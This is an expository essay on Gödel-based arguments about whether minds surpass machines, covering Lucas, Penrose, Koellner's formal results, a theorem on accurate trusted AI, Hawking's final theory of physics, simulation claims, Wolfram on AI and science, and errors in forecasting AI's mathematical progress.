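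An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Turing had pointed out that a person can defeat only one machine at a time in this way, and that another machine might do better. Lucas replied that defeating one is enough. He described the dispute as a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine and claim it can do everything a mind can do, and Lucas then finds something that machine cannot do.

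Step 3 fails. Gödel's proof shows that *if* the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can usually prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must know that the system is consistent, and for many systems nobody does. Koellner's example from 2018 was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom, which is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. The 2026 proof settled that case, but if we replace the hypothesis with "Antihydra never halts", nobody knows whether the resulting system is consistent. The consistency of a system that reproduced a whole human brain would be much harder to judge.

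Lucas tried to answer this difficulty by arguing that people who contradict themselves treat the contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to assert anything at all. His argument shows at most that people try to be consistent. They may still hold contradictory beliefs they have not noticed, and an engineer could build a machine that also withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction.

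### Penrose's second argument

Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Its second argument does not require anyone to examine a complicated system and see that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, summarizes it in steps like these:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. Call this assumption "I am F".
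2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, given the assumption, F is sound. F is still sound if we add the true statement "I am F" to it. Call the larger system F′.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But F′ consists of my reasoning together with the assumption I have just made, so it should be able to prove whatever I can see on that assumption.
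6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same argument works for any other formal system.

Chalmers considered this much better than earlier arguments of its kind, but he found a flaw in step 2, where Penrose assumes that he knows his own reasoning is sound. Being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that one is a machine. Take a sentence G that means "I do not believe G", where believing something means being able to establish it with certainty. I can work out that if I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. So if I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can conclude that I do not believe G. But that is what G means, so I now believe G, and my beliefs are inconsistent.

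This reasoning does not involve programs or formal systems. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the idea that a formal system captures his reasoning, but certainty about one's own consistency is enough to produce the contradiction. Lucas's argument needs the same premise but leaves it out. If a machine matches his mind, knowing that the machine is consistent amounts to knowing that he is consistent.

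Penrose (1996) replied that a mind can trust itself if it limits the kinds of claims it makes. He imagined a believer that asserts every true statement of the form "this program never halts" and nothing else. It can, without contradiction, privately recognise that all its assertions are true, because G is not a statement of that form. The example shows that some kinds of self-trust are harmless. But Penrose's argument also reasons from "I am F", which isn't of that form either, and attempts to formalize the argument have difficulty with statements that go beyond arithmetic.

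### What logicians have proved about each half

Koellner assessed the early arguments in a formal theory of arithmetic, truth and what an idealized mind can know. The theory assumes that the mind knows all the truths of first-order logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. These assumptions favour Lucas, since the more the mind knows, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses a machine. William Reinhardt proved in 1986 that Gödel's disjunction follows from them. He and Timothy Carlson also settled which forms of the claim that the mind is a machine are compatible with them:

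| Claim | Compatible with the theory? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealized mind | Yes | Reinhardt, 1985 |
| The mind knows that some machine matches it | Yes | Carlson, 2000 |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it | No | Reinhardt, 1985 |

These principles therefore allow the mind to know that it is a machine, but not which machine it is. Lucas's argument supports only the "no" in the last row.

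Penrose's second argument needs a richer theory, in which statements can refer to their own truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed such a theory, DTK, with safeguards against paradoxes such as "this statement is false". He proved that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, that Penrose's argument is invalid there, and that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Adding stronger principles about what the mind can prove does not change these results. Cheng (2020), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, quotes Koellner's conclusion that the two halves are probably "absolutely undecidable", unless they are too vague to be true or false.

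According to Koellner, two steps of Penrose's argument treat a statement as true and knowable although it is not definitely true or false in DTK. Corradini and Galvan (2021) partly defend the argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, arguing that these steps become legitimate if one interprets the statements as being about arithmetic. They concede that this does not prove Penrose's conclusion, but it does show that if some formal system can derive all the arithmetic people can know, people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, however, reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument, and that a modified version works only because of a pathological feature of the theory behind it.

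Even if Corradini and Galvan are right, a difference between minds and machines would not mean that minds are better. In a later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they accept that a machine might prove arithmetical statements that no human could ever know. They argue that people could not then know that the machine was consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only arithmetical truths. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". But a similar argument works for soundness, the property of proving only truths. If people could be certain that the machine was sound, they could learn any of its theorems by checking that the machine had proved it, so none would be beyond human knowledge.

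### AI that people trust

A recent theorem seems at first to revive Lucas's conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate.
- It reaches *human level* if it can solve every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

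Their paper appeared at the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing. The proof adapts Turing's and Gödel's arguments. Suppose that an AI called A judges whether programs always halt. Write a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A:

1. G checks whether the record shows a genuine run in which A certified that P always halts. If it doesn't, G stops.
2. If it does, G runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's.
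3. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts.
4. But an accurate A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that run. G would then have to produce an output different from its own.

Mathematics alone proves only that if A is accurate, G always halts. A may be able to prove this too. People who trust A add the premise that A is accurate and conclude that G always halts. If A reasoned the same way, it would certify G, and A cannot do that if it is accurate. People avoid this problem because G is built to defeat A, not them. But if A is inaccurate, their proof has a false premise, and G might run forever.

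The theorem is valid because Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption that Lucas needed and could not justify. For the same reason, it does not separate people from machines. A second AI that trusted A could also certify G. If a person's reasoning could be written as a program, there would be a program like G that she could not certify but an AI that trusted her could. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose, and do not claim that people reason better than AI in general.

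"Human level" is also a demanding standard here, because an AI misses it by failing once. An AI that could cure every disease and prove every theorem in every textbook would still fall short if it declined to answer the question about G. Its developers could train a new version to answer that question, but the new version would be unable to certify some other program.

Two variations make the result less artificial. In one, A must predict whether a program will halt within T steps. The program runs A on this question and stops if A predicts it will not halt in time. An accurate A cannot give the right answer until almost T steps have passed, although anyone who trusts A can see the answer at once. This limits only how quickly A can answer, since A could find out by watching the program for T steps.

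The other variation lets A give probabilities, provided that they are within 0.25 of the true ones and that A always halts. There is then a program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent but about which A always declines to answer. Allowing some uncertainty therefore does not remove the limit, but Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

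### A final theory of physics

Stephen Hawking once expected physicists to find a complete theory of the universe, perhaps quite soon. He meant a set of rules that would let us, in principle, predict the future as accurately as we liked from the state of the universe at one time. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) explained why he now suspected that no finite number of statements could do this.

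He gave two reasons for connecting this with Gödel. The first is that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so unprovable mathematics, such as perhaps Goldbach's conjecture, could make some physical questions unanswerable. He set this reason aside himself, because one can test the conjecture for any particular even number by trying every way to split it into two numbers.

He gave more weight to the second reason. Physicists and their theories are part of the universe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and one might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. He added that storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole, which limits how much detail any model inside the universe can contain.

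Self-reference alone does not make a theory incomplete. A textbook on gravity falls when dropped, and its equations describe the fall without paradox. The limit on stored information restricts how much anyone can record about the state of the universe, but the laws might still fit on a page. Hawking offered incompleteness as an analogy and did not claim to derive his conclusion from Gödel's theorem.

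In *Gödel and Physics*, Barrow distinguishes finding the laws of nature from predicting their consequences. He sees no reason why incompleteness should hinder the search for the laws, though he expects it to limit some predictions. The spectral gap result is a good example of such a limit, because it concerns materials whose laws are completely known.

The logician Torkel Franzén made a more general criticism in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). People have applied the incompleteness theorem to the Bible, which is not a formal system. A final theory of physics could be a formal system, and would then leave some statements about whole numbers undecided. But Franzén pointed out that the theorem does not show whether the theory's description of the physical world is complete. Hawking's conclusion would require a separate argument that some physical law or event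 corresponds to those undecided statements.

### A simulated universe

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) also uses undecidability, in this case to argue that our universe is certainly not a computer simulation. The paper divides a theory of everything into two parts. One consists of ordinary laws that a computer could follow. The other is a "non-algorithmic" layer, which contains a concept of truth that no formal system can capture and accounts for the truths the first part cannot prove. According to the paper, a simulation could reproduce only the first part because it is a program.

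The computer science student Evan Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replied that incompleteness limits what we can know about a system, not what the system can do. For example, no program can answer every question about which patterns will eventually appear in Rule 110, but a laptop can run Rule 110 until its memory runs out. The laptop applies the rule to one row after another without having to prove anything about later rows. A computer could simulate a universe in the same way, even if the universe's inhabitants could ask questions that no program can answer.

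The conclusion would follow if events in nature depended on answers that no program can compute, which would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false. Faizal and colleagues give no evidence of such events. They build the uncomputable layer into their theory, so of course a computer cannot reproduce it. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) objects that an appeal to non-algorithmic understanding is closer to theology or poetry than to physics. The physicist Aatif Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, defends the paper as important. Undecidability gives us no reason to think that the universe is not a simulation, though it may well not be one.

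### Wolfram on AI and science

In his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram used computational irreducibility to argue for a limit on AI. To solve science completely, he argued, an AI would have to predict the outcome of any natural process without working through every step. Irreducible processes do not allow this, so he concluded that AI will never completely solve science. He illustrated the point by training neural networks to predict mathematical functions, cellular automata and the motion of three bodies under gravity. They generally did well when the behaviour was simple and badly when it was complicated.

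Part of this argument is correct. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some processes have no large shortcut that works from every starting point, so no AI can find one. A superintelligence therefore could not predict everything instantly, as the AI Impacts essay on chaos also argued. The experiments add little to this, because they tested particular small networks, and a network can fail to find a pattern that exists.

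The argument does not establish how much of science is irreducible. Nobody has derived the irreducibility of cells, materials or economies from their laws, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows why failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Wolfram himself expects AI to be useful for finding what he calls "pockets" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. His argument doesn't limit how many pockets remain or how valuable they are.

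Much of science also does not require predicting an outcome without simulating or observing it. A chemist who wants to know whether a drug binds to a protein can run a simulation or do an experiment, and an AI can do the same with more computing power. Engineers can often avoid irreducible behaviour because they only need to find one bridge design whose behaviour they can predict, not predict the behaviour of every possible design. An AI designing a medicine or a battery could likewise reject candidates that are too hard to analyse.

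Finally, irreducibility limits human scientists too, and they have still learned a great deal. Irreducible processes therefore cannot by themselves prevent an AI from learning much more. Wolfram's argument rules out an AI that knows the outcome of everything in advance, but it contains no estimate of how far AI could surpass human scientists.

### Mistaking human failure for a formal limit

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring a formal limit without a theorem that establishes it. Hawking suggested that Goldbach's conjecture might be unprovable, but the only evidence was that mathematicians had failed to prove it for 260 years. In Apostolos Doxiadis's novel *Uncle Petros and Goldbach's Conjecture*, a mathematician who has spent his life on the problem consoles himself with the same idea. Some people also wondered whether Fermat's Last Theorem was unprovable, until Wiles proved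 it in the 1990s.

Decades of failed attempts to prove a conjecture like Goldbach's are weak grounds for claiming that the usual axioms cannot settle it. A calculation could refute Goldbach's conjecture if it were false, so a proof that the axioms cannot settle it would also prove the conjecture.

Unprovability also depends on the axioms. Cheng noted in 2020 that nobody had determined whether Peano arithmetic can prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if it can't, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, because Wiles's proof is not restricted to Peano arithmetic.

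This error leads forecasters to treat a difficult problem as an impossible one. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 believed the Riemann hypothesis was unprovable. She would have given no chance of a proof by any date, however quickly AI improved, because more computing doesn't change what follows from the axioms. If she had treated it as a hard search problem, each improvement in AI would have been a reason to raise her estimate. The error distorts forecasts most for the oldest and most famous problems, because they have the longest records of human failure.

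### Mistaking possibility for a prediction

The lack of a theorem proving a problem unsolvable does not mean that AI will solve it. People may assume that it does when they overcorrect after learning that failure to solve a problem doesn't prove it impossible. No theorem rules out finding the Ramsey number R(6,6), but nobody knows whether there is a proof of its value short enough to find, so a superhuman AI might find one next year or never.

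In OpenAI's October release, the model fully solved about 234 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Both errors would have led to a bad forecast. A forecaster who took human failure as proof of impossibility would have expected it to solve none, and one who thought AI would solve everything not known to be impossible would have expected it to solve them all. Theorems about what is possible don't show how well a model searches or how hard the problems are. To predict how many it will solve, a forecaster needs evidence of both, such as the model's success rate on a sample of similar problems.

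The second error is larger in sciences that depend on experiments. A proof needs no new data, but better reasoning cannot recover facts that nobody has measured. To learn how many patients are alive ten years after a new treatment, researchers must normally wait ten years. An AI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but checking that the sign was reliable could itself take years of following patients. It might also run thousands of trials at once, if enough patients and hospitals took part, but no single trial would finish sooner. A forecast of superhuman medicine based only on how fast AI proves theorems would therefore be too optimistic, even though no law of logic or physics rules out a cure.
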